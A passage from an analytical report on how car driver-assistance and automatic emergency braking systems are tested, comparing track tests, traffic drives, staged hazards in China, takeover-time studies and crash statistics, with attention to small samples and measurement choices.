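The night totals for the two kinds of clothing are almost the same, 12 and 13 of 20, although high-visibility clothing seems to have helped two cars and hindered one. The Accord warned and braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothes. With high-visibility clothes, it did neither in any run and hit the dummy at full speed every time. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The CR-V's similar failure with the reflective jacket makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the cars, clothing and lighting all differed.

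If 1% of the pedestrians an Accord meets at night wore such clothes, its failure to respond to them would lower its overall response rate only from 60% to 59.4%. For someone repairing the road at night, though, the relevant result is that the car responded in none of the five trials.

The Tesla's daytime result depended partly on the test procedure. The car warned the driver in all five runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes but never applied its emergency brakes. When the test driver lifted off the accelerator, the electric motor slowed the car enough to miss the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The motor would not have slowed the car this way if the driver had missed the warning and kept a foot on the accelerator.

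### Darkness and rain since 2019

All 16 night runs in AAA's 2019 study ended in a collision, without a warning or any braking. Chance can't plausibly explain the later improvement to 12 successes in 20 runs, and the 2019 figure no longer fairly describes new cars. Cars also got better at avoiding an adult crossing in daylight, from 40% of runs at 32 km/h in 2019, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems 'Perform Inconsistently'* reported, to 90% at 40 km/h in 2025.

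The 2019 study also had a child dummy dart out from between two cars, much like the pedestrian behind the van. The test cars hit it in 89% of runs at 32 km/h. AAA's 2025 study used only an adult dummy crossing in full view, so it can't show how much cars have improved in this harder case.

The Malibu still braked later in the dark. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, it started to brake 9.4 to 11.5 metres away by day and, in the night runs where it braked at all, 7.0 to 8.9 metres away. Even at a deceleration of 1 g, near the peak in most of these runs, a car needs 6.3 metres to stop from 40 km/h, plus the distance it travels while brake pressure builds up. Starting to brake two or three metres later can therefore turn a comfortable stop into a collision.

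In 2021, AAA tested driving assistance in simulated rain, using a spray that imitated moderate to heavy rainfall on the windscreen but left the road dry. *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* (Butcher, 2021) reports that cars with emergency braking hit a stopped vehicle in 17% of runs at 40 km/h and 33% at 56 km/h. Lane keeping assistance let the car leave its lane in 69% of runs, according to AAA's *Rained Out*. AAA also tested a dirty windscreen, which had no overall effect.

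A dry road let AAA study the sensors' view separately from tyre grip, but it also made the test easier than driving on a wet road. The 2025 tests took place on dry asphalt, so they didn't measure whether assistants now cope better with rain. Changing the scenario also exposed weaknesses. The Next Web's *Assisted driving systems fail to avoid head-on collisions, study warns* (2022) reported that three cars AAA tested that year approached slower vehicles and cyclists from behind without difficulty, but all three repeatedly hit an oncoming car or a crossing cyclist.

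### The same cars on a track and on the road

IIHS (2018) tested five cars on a track and on public roads. The cars were from model years 2016 to 2018, and all had the institute's top rating for emergency braking. On the track, each approached a stationary target at 50 km/h with adaptive cruise control on, and none hit it. On public roads, engineers saw every car except the Tesla Model 3 fail to respond to stopped vehicles at some point. In one case, a Mercedes-Benz E-Class travelling at about 90 km/h briefly detected a pickup truck waiting at a traffic light, then lost it and continued at the same speed until the engineer braked.

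This is good evidence that the track result was too favourable, but more than one condition changed. On the road, the Mercedes was going much faster and approaching a real truck in uncontrolled surroundings. IIHS could not tell which difference mattered. It also didn't report how many stopped vehicles the cars met, so there is no failure rate to compare with the track result.

IIHS counted runs when it tested steering on three curves and three hills on open roads without traffic. Hills are difficult because the crest blocks the view of the lane markings beyond it.

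| Car | Stayed in lane on curves | Stayed in lane on hills |
|---|---|---|
| BMW 5 series | 3 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Tesla Model S | 17 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Volvo S90 | 9 of 17 | 9 of 16 |

The Model S was far better than the E-Class on curves and far worse on hills, so a test on only one of these kinds of road would have given the wrong ranking for the other. The Model 3 did well on both, but it slowed down unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, including seven times where trees cast shadows on the road. A test on a track without trees probably wouldn't have revealed this needless braking. These cars and their software are now eight or more years old, so their failure counts can't be used to judge current models.

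### Did manufacturers tune their systems to the tests?

Euro NCAP had tested whether lane support intervened properly when a crash was about to happen, and had assumed that manufacturers would not sell systems that irritated their customers the rest of the time. In November 2023, its secretary-general, Michiel van Ratingen, told Australian journalists that many manufacturers had instead used the test "as a blueprint" and stopped once they met it (Newton, 2023, *“Rotten apple” car brands blamed for poor lane keeping systems*). He also blamed development times as short as two years, which leave little room for testing on real roads.

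Van Ratingen complained mainly about systems that steer too aggressively in ordinary traffic. This failure can lead to deaths if drivers respond by switching the system off, but a track test made up of emergencies can't detect it. He said a two-hour drive was enough to identify the worst cars.

Newton's article quotes no manufacturer in reply and gives the industry's defence only through van Ratingen. He said manufacturers had told journalists that Euro NCAP was forcing them to fit such systems, but he rejected this, saying they had wanted the points for marketing. The two positions overlap, because both describe a rating that rewarded manufacturers for fitting the systems and did not penalise bad behaviour in everyday driving.

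Van Ratingen named no brands in the article and presented no measurements. He referred to both "a few rotten apples" and "many vehicle manufacturers", so it is unclear how many companies he was accusing. Newton mentions that reviewers had criticised lane support or other assistance in two five-star cars, the GWM Tank 300 and the Chery Omoda 5. Tuning a car to the test would produce a high score and poor behaviour on the road, but so would hurried development in which nobody checked how the car performed outside the test.

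The track experiments provide firmer evidence that the assistants perform well only under narrow conditions, but they do not establish why. Palao and colleagues found assistants that did well at the standard test points but much worse close to them. Kidd and Spivey warn that the detailed requirements for test dummies may encourage software that works only for dummies that meet them. Neither study examined how the manufacturers had developed their systems. To show that manufacturers deliberately tuned their systems to the tests, investigators would need design records, or software settings that match the official test points and have no other engineering reason.

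Manufacturers could also tune their assistants to the new variations. Perez and colleagues expect them to meet most of Euro NCAP's new requirements by recalibrating their control software, a one-time cost, instead of buying better sensors for every car. Recalibration could make an assistant steadier in general, or only in the published variations. Testers could find out which by trying unpublished ones.

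## Tests in traffic and staged hazards on real roads

Public roads include variation that no published test protocol specifies in advance, and testers use them in two ways. Some drive in ordinary traffic and count the problems, meeting situations about as often as other drivers on the same roads at the same hours. Others close a road and stage a hazard, which produces many emergencies in a few days but doesn't show how often drivers meet them.

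### Five cars in Los Angeles traffic

For AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers drove five 2024 models with Level 2 systems on motorways around Los Angeles over five weekdays in October 2024. Each car covered about 342 miles at an average speed of 21 mph. The cars followed the same routes at the same time, with at least one other vehicle between them. Six drivers swapped cars between sessions, and each drove every car, so one unusually nervous driver could not worsen the results of just one model.

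AAA defined a notable event as any situation that the driver judged the system had not handled adequately, whether or not the driver took over. The drivers recorded 533 notable events, or one every 3.2 miles, and intervened in 451 of them by braking, steering or accelerating. The most common problem was a poor response to a cut-in, when another vehicle moves into the lane directly ahead.

| Type of event | Events | Driver intervened | Miles between events, hands-on systems | Miles between events, hands-off systems |
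|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a cut-in | 199 | 179 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 | 8.4 | 22.9 |
| Did not set off again after a stop | 71 | 71 | 14.6 | 688.5 |
| Steering or speed control switched off | 57 | 55 | 21.7 | 68.8 |
| Braked too little or too late | 43 | 30 | 27.6 | 114.7 |
| Other | 12 | 6 | 113.3 | 229.5 |
| All | 533 | 451 | 2.3 | 7.2 |

These figures are not crash rates. A car that fails to move when the queue does is a nuisance but seldom a danger. The lane-centring events ranged from driving slightly off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles, and the count does not separate them by severity. Nobody knows how many of the 451 interventions prevented a collision. The cars covered 1,708 miles in total, about a thousandth of the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show that a car crashes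 no more often than a human driver.

Drivers also brake for cut-ins in cars without assistance, and AAA had no manually driven car for comparison. Its results don't include the number of cut-ins the systems handled well, although drivers had a button for marking good performance. The systems handled half of the cut-ins badly if there were 400 in all, but 5% if there were 4,000.

The following-distance setting also matters. AAA chose the shortest distance in four of the cars because longer ones had attracted too many cut-ins in trial drives. The Lexus allowed only its second-shortest setting. A customer who prefers a longer gap would probably encounter more cut-ins but have more time to respond to each.

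AAA notes that Americans drive an average of 29.1 miles a day, which takes about an hour, and concludes that users of these systems should expect to intervene several times a day. The rate per mile implies nearly eight interventions a day, while the rate per minute implies fewer than six. Both estimates are for a day driven entirely in Los Angeles congestion, and AAA acknowledges that many people don't drive in such traffic every day.

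The Honda, Mazda and Volkswagen had hands-on systems, which require the driver to hold the wheel. The Ford and Lexus had hands-off systems, which let the driver release it on motorways the manufacturer has mapped. Notable events were three times as frequent with the hands-on systems, but the size of that difference depends heavily on the Mazda CX-30, which had 218 of the 437 hands-on events. In 60 of those, it failed to set off after a stop. Without the Mazda, the hands-on systems had one event every 3.1 miles.

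The count for the hands-off systems also leaves out 126 occasions when the car prompted the driver to hold the wheel again but kept steering and controlling its speed. Including them would give one event every 3.1 miles for these systems as well. AAA reasonably excluded them because hands-on systems have no equivalent. Still, comparing two cars with three can't show whether the mapped roads, better sensors or something else caused the difference.

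The evaluation included no matching track runs, so it can't show how much earlier tests understated these problems. But it did include conditions that an empty track lacks, such as dense traffic. AAA suggests that vehicles close ahead and alongside hide the lane markings in such traffic, which may have contributed to the poor lane centring.

### Speed limits scored by distance and by event

A system's score also depends on how testers count its mistakes. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses cars for insurers, showed this with intelligent speed assistance, which uses map data, a camera that reads signs, or both to show the driver the current speed limit. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, European Union rules require the display to be correct for at least 90% of the distance in a 250-mile test. Thatcham drove three cars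 for a little over 4,500 miles and scored them both by distance and by whether they showed the right limit each time the limit changed.

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars reached 90% by distance on real roads, so the gap between the columns comes from how a failure is defined, not from an unrealistic test. A car that shows the old limit for the first 200 metres of a five-kilometre stretch is right for 96% of the distance but wrong when the driver most needs the information. The Tesla and the BMW also looked almost equal when scored by distance, but the other score separated them by nearly eight percentage points.

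Neither score measures how large an error is. Thatcham's chief engineer for driving assistance told Auto Express that the Tesla's wrong readings were usually 10 mph out, while the BMW's were much further off. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in Britain, including 5 and 100 mph, as Awan (2026) reported in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*. If adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, such a reading can make the car brake or accelerate sharply. Thatcham wants approval tests to count limit changes too, and Euro NCAP's draft rating protocol, *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), awards points for both measures.

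### Dongchedi's staged hazards

Three weeks of ordinary driving may not include a child running into the road. In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi published tests in which it staged such hazards for 36 models on sale in China. It ran six scenarios on a 15-kilometre stretch of motorway, which Driving Enthusiast's *EPIC FAIL* (2025) describes, and nine more on closed city roads with 26 of the models. Some Level 2 functions work only on public roads that the system recognises, so the cars might not have been able to use them on a test track.

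The average pass rate across all 15 scenarios was 35.74%, according to Bridging News. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reports that the cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%). Results varied greatly between scenarios.

| Scenario | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A boar runs across the road | Motorway | One car avoided it |
| Roadworks, with a truck jutting into the lane | Motorway, night | 47% of cars avoided the danger |
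| A scooter leaves a group and changes lane | City, day | 38% passed |
| Four children run out | City, day | 58% stopped in time; 11 of 26 cars hit the dummies |
| A broken-down car with a warning triangle | City, day | No car hit it |

In the sudden-obstacle scenario, the car ahead swerved into another lane and revealed a stationary vehicle, while traffic on the left kept the tested car from following. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* gives no exact pass rate for this scenario but reports that most cars did poorly or only moderately well in every motorway scenario. The Xiaomi SU7 reacted quickly, released the brakes for a moment, then braked again and crashed. Many cars in the motorway tests first tried to steer into an occupied lane and lost the time they needed to brake.

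Some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier tests of emergency braking seemed to do worse with the Level 2 system in control. If so, testing each function separately can miss failures that arise when one function hands over to another. Dongchedi did not repeat the scenario with the Level 2 system switched off, which would have been a direct check.

Dongchedi's motorway tests produced at most 139 failures, not the "216 crashes" in Electrek's headline. The figure of 216 is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios, but Dongchedi carried out only 183 of those runs, and 44 ended in a pass. A car could also fail without crashing, as the Tesla Model 3 did in the city scenario with the broken-down car. Electrek acknowledges in the article that the number may involve "a little poetic license".

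The missing runs probably made the motorway results look better. Some cars were too damaged to continue, including a Mercedes C-Class that lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar. For some of the harder scenarios, such as a vehicle merging aggressively from a slip road, Dongchedi entered only the best performer from each brand.

### What one attempt can show

Dongchedi stated that each car attempted each scenario once. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes a second try for a Model 3 that had entered a cycle lane at a roundabout, so there seem to have been exceptions. For most cars, though, each scenario produced either one pass, which is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, or one failure, which is compatible with any rate down to 5%.

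Adding up a car's results helps only a little. Both Teslas passed five of the six motorway scenarios, and the Aito M9 passed three. If all of them had the same chance of passing, a gap of at least two between a Tesla and the Aito would still occur about 55% of the time. (This is Fisher's exact test again, and it treats the scenarios as equally difficult.)

Chance alone does not explain the differences between the cars' scores. If every car had a 24% chance of passing each motorway scenario, the probability that two or more of the 36 would pass five out of six would be below 1%. But much of the order between the best and the worst could change if Dongchedi repeated the tests. The average is more reliable than any single car's score. The cars passed 147 of 416 runs, which gives a pass rate of about 31% to 40% for this mixture of cars and scenarios, if the runs were independent.

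Results within a brand were hard to explain. On the motorway, the Aito M9 passed three of six scenarios, the M8 one of six and the M7 two of five. The cheaper M7 got past the truck at the roadworks, but the M9 did not. Electrek took this as a sign that the systems are inconsistent, which may be true, but luck could produce the same pattern. The cars may also have differed in their hardware or software. In *组合驾驶辅助*, a Chinese article on driving assistance, 马 (2025) explains that the same function can perform differently in two models of one brand, and lists differences in chips, algorithms and the number and position of sensors as causes of uneven ability.

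The city results give some support to the second explanation, because cars with similar systems tended to behave alike even when they came from different brands. The Luxeed R7 and the Avatr 12, which both use Huawei's system, came second and third.

Repeating the tests would have been expensive, because ten attempts at all 15 scenarios for 36 cars would take 5,400 runs, many of which would damage the car. Even then, a car that passed five of ten attempts could have a true pass rate anywhere between 19% and 81%. Regulators make a similar compromise. The notes on a draft Chinese safety standard for Level 2 systems (全国汽车标准化技术委员会, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, 2025) prescribe one run of each track test but add 72 hours of driving on each type of road where the system works.

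### Were the tests fair?

Some bloggers objected that Dongchedi had chosen extreme scenarios that drivers are unlikely to meet. They are right that 35.74% should not be read as the share of ordinary driving, or even of ordinary hazards, that the cars can handle, because Dongchedi picked the scenarios to resemble typical accidents and weighted them equally, however rare they are. A boar on a motorway is rare, but scooters often change lanes in Chinese cities, and most of the cars failed that scenario too.

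The tests seem to have covered difficult events in mostly easy conditions. None took place in heavy rain or fog, and all the city runs were in daylight.

Other critics said that speeds and following distances varied between models. Dongchedi maintained that it had tested all the cars under the same standardised conditions. Small differences can change the result of a test with a sudden obstacle. If a stationary vehicle comes into view 70 metres ahead on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 44 metres to stop, which leaves the assistant 0.95 seconds to react. At 110 km/h the car needs 53 metres, which leaves only 0.56 seconds. Reducing the distance to 60 metres at 100 km/h has almost the same effect.

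Forcing every car to keep the same distance would have only partly solved the problem, because keeping too short a gap is itself a dangerous failure of the assistant. Dongchedi's test driver often remarked that the cars were following too closely. A tester could run the scenario twice, once with the car's usual gap and once with a fixed one, to separate poor following from poor braking.

Critics also alleged human interference and blocked sensors in some runs. Bridging News reports these allegations without evidence that would settle them. The targets were artificial, as they are on a track, and a car that misses a model boar might recognise a live one. In all these runs the human driver's role was to let the assistant act, so a failure does not show that an attentive owner would have crashed. The tests did not examine whether an owner could take over in time.

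The manufacturers' responses tended to reflect how well their cars had done. Elon Musk reposted the video and said Tesla had achieved the top results in China despite having no local training data. An executive at GAC Toyota pointed out that its bZ3X had passed seven of the nine city scenarios, but added that even the most advanced systems only assist the driver. The Huawei-backed group of brands that includes Aito and Luxeed acknowledged the test but declined to comment. An executive at Voyah, which did not take part, said the results showed an industry-wide weakness in recognising unusual obstacles and called for mandatory national standards.

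Dongchedi answered that it had not meant to rank brands and that the results applied only to the scenarios it had staged. Its own figures support the second point. Great Wall's Wey Lanshan was among the best cars on the motorway but among the worst in the city, so a buyer who saw only one of the two videos would have misjudged the car.

### A larger Chinese programme and its 62.58%

The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute later tested more than 40 popular models. The tests covered over 20 motorway scenarios, including a forceful cut-in, an animal crossing and a car ahead that suddenly leaves the lane, and more than 30 city scenarios with roundabouts, pedestrians and motorcycles. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports that thousands of runs and an analysis of over a thousand real accidents showed that the technology had improved significantly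 overall.

The 62.58% in the headline is the share of new passenger cars sold in China between January and July 2025 that had a Level 2 system. Reading it as a pass rate would make these cars look far better than those Dongchedi tested. GMT8 Press' *The penetration rate of passenger cars with combination driving assistance systems* (2025) cites the industry ministry for a share of 62.6%, or 7.76 million cars. By July 2026 the share had risen to 70.5%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). These sales figures show how many drivers now rely on the systems, but they don't measure how often the systems fail.

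GMT8 Press gives no pass rate for the institute's tests and no earlier result to measure the improvement against. The number of runs also does not show how often the institute repeated each test. Forty cars and 50 scenarios make 2,000 combinations, so a few thousand runs would allow only one or two attempts at each. The institute's conclusion is compatible with Dongchedi's results, because assistants can improve a great deal from one year to the next and still fail most of a set of difficult scenarios.

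## Studies of the human driver who must take over

Dongchedi's test drivers let the assistants act, but a customer using a Level 2 system has to step in when it makes a mistake. A test of the assistant alone doesn't measure how often drivers do this. If the assistant fails with probability f, and the driver then fails to correct the mistake with probability m, the two together fail with probability f × m.

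Suppose the assistant from the worked example fails in 2.45% of scenarios and its driver misses 5% of those failures. Together they fail in about 0.12% of scenarios. An update then halves the assistant's failure rate, but the driver comes to trust it, pays less attention and misses 15% of the failures. The joint rate rises to about 0.18%, so the car is less safe even though the assistant has improved. Researchers also have to measure m in the situations where the assistant fails, because darkness or heavy rain can hide a pedestrian from both the driver and the assistant.

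### How long a takeover takes

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a takeover into four stages, in which the driver perceives a problem, makes sense of the situation, decides what to do and responds. Most studies concern Level 3 systems, which ask the driver to take over. These studies often measure takeover time from this request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%.

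*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. An analysis it cites covers 520 takeover cases, with mean times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds and an overall average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Takeover time depends on urgency, traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand. The times are also skewed, because some drivers take far longer than the average. People who never respond have no takeover time, so an average can leave them out. In *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA mentions four participants who did not try to take control.

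A failure is harder to notice in a Level 2 system because the system may give no warning, which *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* calls a silent failure. Takeover times measured from a request don't include the time a driver needs to notice such a failure. A warning can also come too late to help. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane.

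The pedestrian behind the van comes into view 1.4 seconds before impact. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds to reach the brake would hit the pedestrian first, so only a driver already watching the road could help.

Drivers can move their hands or feet to take control of the car before they have worked out what is around it. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a takeover before they looked at the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving.

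The driver's action also takes time to have an effect. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They removed those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206. Among the drivers who braked or steered, 65.6% started before the assistant switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so the 65.6% may reflect how the systems switch off more than the drivers' foresight.

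In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistant switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Some of that decline is expected because Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the gap was still shrinking. They estimate that the car took a median of 2.1 seconds to stop closing in or return to its earlier safety margin, and more than five seconds in about a quarter of cases. An experiment that stops timing when the driver touches the brake misses this period.

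### Simulators and real roads

Most takeover research uses driving simulators, so the reality gap matters here too, except that now it is a person who may behave differently.

A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the road, and relative validity if a change in conditions has the same effect in both. In an example from *Beyond Basics*, a simulator may get the scores of both drunk and sober drivers wrong and still reproduce the effect of alcohol. Suppose drivers take over in 3 seconds in a simulator, or 4 if they are holding a phone, but in 2.1 and 2.8 seconds on the road. That simulator would be good enough for finding out whether phones slow drivers down, but not for deciding how early a car must warn them.

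Eriksson and Stanton timed drivers in a simulator as they switched between automated and manual control without any urgency, then repeated the experiment on the road with a matched sample. According to *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator*, average switching times in both directions were about 30% shorter on the road.

In this case the simulator made drivers look slower than they were, so its results would give too little confidence in them. But the drivers could choose when to take over, and those in the simulator took anywhere from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The result can't be used to correct simulator times for emergencies, where drivers have no such choice.

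In *Quantifying Behavioral Fidelity in CARLA using Naturalistic Drone Data* (2026), 25 people drove through simulated versions of German motorway scenes that drones had recorded. They braked realistically when other vehicles cut in, but how well the results carried over to real driving varied between types of scenario.

Researchers disagree about what counts as proof that a simulator is valid. *Beyond Basics* accepts absolute validity when simulator and road results show no statistically significant difference. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (2024) rightly warns against this, because a study with few participants can easily miss a real difference. It recommends testing for equivalence instead. For takeover times, researchers might decide in advance that a difference of up to 0.2 seconds would not matter, then check whether the data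 rule out anything larger.

### Who takes part

Studies on real roads avoid the problems of a simulator, but they are expensive and often small. Two of the most detailed come from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which lent cars to volunteers for four weeks. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied drivers of a Tesla Model 3, and *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied drivers of a Volvo S90. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used a car that seemed to drive itself in traffic jams but had a hidden human driver.

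| Study | Participants | Men | Age | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | 14 | 12 | 25 to 58, average 39 | No experience with Level 2 systems |
| Reagan and colleagues | 29 | 18 | Group averages of 42 to 47 | Boston-area motorway commuters, all with some college education |
| Bazilinskyy and colleagues | 8 | 6 | Not recorded | Dutch driving assessors who train examiners |

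None of these descriptions mentions disabled drivers. Wang and Zhou's sample is much larger, but it comes mostly from North America and includes drives contributed by users of openpilot, an add-on driving assistant. These users probably know more about driving assistants than the average owner.

It is unclear how much the narrow range of ages matters. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took longer to take over than younger ones in the same conditions, and another that found no significant difference. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an analysis of 129 studies that found no consistent effect of age. Takeover time may also be the wrong measure for this question. Another study in Liang and colleagues' review found that older people preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15, although hardly anyone needs that long to touch the controls.

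Bazilinskyy and colleagues told driving assessors that they could take their eyes off the road while the system was on, but most kept watching the traffic and prepared to intervene. The researchers note that the sessions were short. People who judge other drivers for a living may also find it unusually hard to stop paying attention, so the result is a poor guide to what a commuter would do.

Small samples are also likely to miss unusual drivers. If 5% of drivers misuse a system badly, a random sample of 14 has a 49% chance of including none of them. The Tesla locks drivers out of its Level 2 system, Autopilot, for the rest of a trip if they ignore its warnings for too long. Mueller and colleagues recorded 16 of these lockouts, 12 of them from one driver. Without that driver, they would have recorded only four.

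### What changes over weeks of use

Reagan and colleagues measured how often the Volvo drivers did something that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. They compared manual driving with driving with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, on motorways and similar roads. The three groups drove the same two cars at different times, with software updates in between. The table shows the percentage of driving time spent on these activities.

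| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

During the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the last two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist was more than three times as high as in the first two, and higher than in manual driving. Researchers who stopped after the first two weeks might have concluded that the system made people more careful.

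However, these two groups rarely used the system. The ten drivers in group B had it on for a total of about 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so their 24.7% amounts to only about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it from eating, grooming and similar activities. The increase was statistically significant for group B but not quite for group A. Group C used Pilot Assist for much longer, almost 26 hours, but its drivers were already distracted about a third of the time in the first two weeks. The evidence that Pilot Assist is associated with more distraction is therefore stronger than the evidence that distraction always takes weeks to develop.

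Apart from the software differences, group C drove much more than groups A and B, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard more about its limits. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan acknowledges that the team could not say for sure whether the software changes caused the differences in results.

The Tesla drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel to infer whether they were holding it, and did not use its cabin camera for this at the time. If a driver ignored the initial visual reminder, the car added sounds, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot.

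Between the first and the fourth week, the number of initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while the number of escalated ones fell by 64%. Around the initial reminders, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and they spent more time looking away from the road. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do other things before the warnings became unpleasant. Once a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week. In 126 cases, drivers used a knee or another part of the body instead of their hands to activate the sensor.

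The researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders, so they can't tell how attentive the drivers were over a whole trip. More frequent reminders also don't always indicate misuse. In 52% of the initial reminders with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, but the sensor had not registered it.

Drivers may compensate for paying less attention by choosing when to use an assistant. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers reported more activities unrelated to driving as they gained experience with automation, but were less likely to report using it in riskier conditions. This makes the comparison with manual driving harder to interpret, since drivers who eat with the system on may do so partly because the road is quiet.

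Researchers also disagree about the role of trust. In the simulator experiment *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more monitored it less. The AAA Foundation unexpectedly found that trust had no apparent influence on attention. Its *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project that may help separate these explanations. The project uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each for up to 18 months, to compare driving with a Level 2 system on and with it available but off. It also examines whether people switch the system on because they are about to do something else or are getting drowsy.

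### When participants expect a failure

A short experiment can also make drivers more alert, because they know that something is likely to happen. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard simulator procedure for Level 3 systems in which each participant has to take over 12 times on a motorway. Repeating takeovers is an efficient way to compare two warning designs, but participants are no longer surprised by the second or third one. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two on-road studies in which responses became faster over repeated rides.

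If 30 people each take over 12 times, the experiment produces 360 takeovers but only 30 first ones. Even if all 30 go well, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate for a first takeover. Giving participants practice is realistic for studying routine interventions, which AAA's drivers in Los Angeles made every few miles. It is much less realistic for studying how a driver takes over when a car that has steered correctly for months drifts towards oncoming traffic.

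*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator test of that kind of failure. The researchers recorded how a Volkswagen and a Tesla behaved on a winding country road and programmed the simulated car to behave the same way. This made the fault realistic, but they also sent regular oncoming traffic past the participants, expecting it to keep them attentive. A commuter on an empty road would have less to keep them watching.

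### Whether monitoring and training help

The Tesla study also provides evidence that driver monitoring works. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and finally one, and drivers became less likely to let a reminder escalate. Someone who glances away often but briefly is probably safer than someone who ignores the road for half a minute. But every car had the reminders, so there was no comparison group without them, and one person accounted for most of the lockouts.

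The reminders also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the message on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before an initial reminder and 56% of the time while it was on. Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier reminders and faster escalation might leave drivers less time for other activities, but they did not test this.

The evidence on training is more limited. *On road Virtual Reality* cites an experiment by Sportillo and colleagues in which people who had practised in a simulator or with a virtual-reality headset responded faster to takeover requests than a comparison group. When a system fails silently, however, the driver gets no request to respond to. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) looked at the problem of getting drivers to engage with training at all, but did not examine whether training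 made them better at taking over.

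## Crash statistics and defect investigations

Crash records cover far more driving than any experiment, and they include the snow, sharp bends and tired drivers that most tests leave out. They also reflect the assistant and the driver together, because a mistake that the driver corrects in time never reaches a police file. But they rarely show what part the assistant played in a crash.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) tries to infer this from millions of crashes. Carmakers use PARTS to pool data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) combines equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Matching the two by vehicle identification number identified the equipment on 7.7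 million crashed cars. The records came from nine manufacturers, not including Tesla, that together accounted for more than 80% of American car sales in 2024.

### Comparing equipment rates

In this study, PARTS took the type of crash each feature is meant to prevent and calculated what share of the cars in those crashes had the feature. It did not calculate crashes per mile. For AEB, it used crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead. PARTS then checked whether the share changed with the road, the weather, the light or the driver's age.

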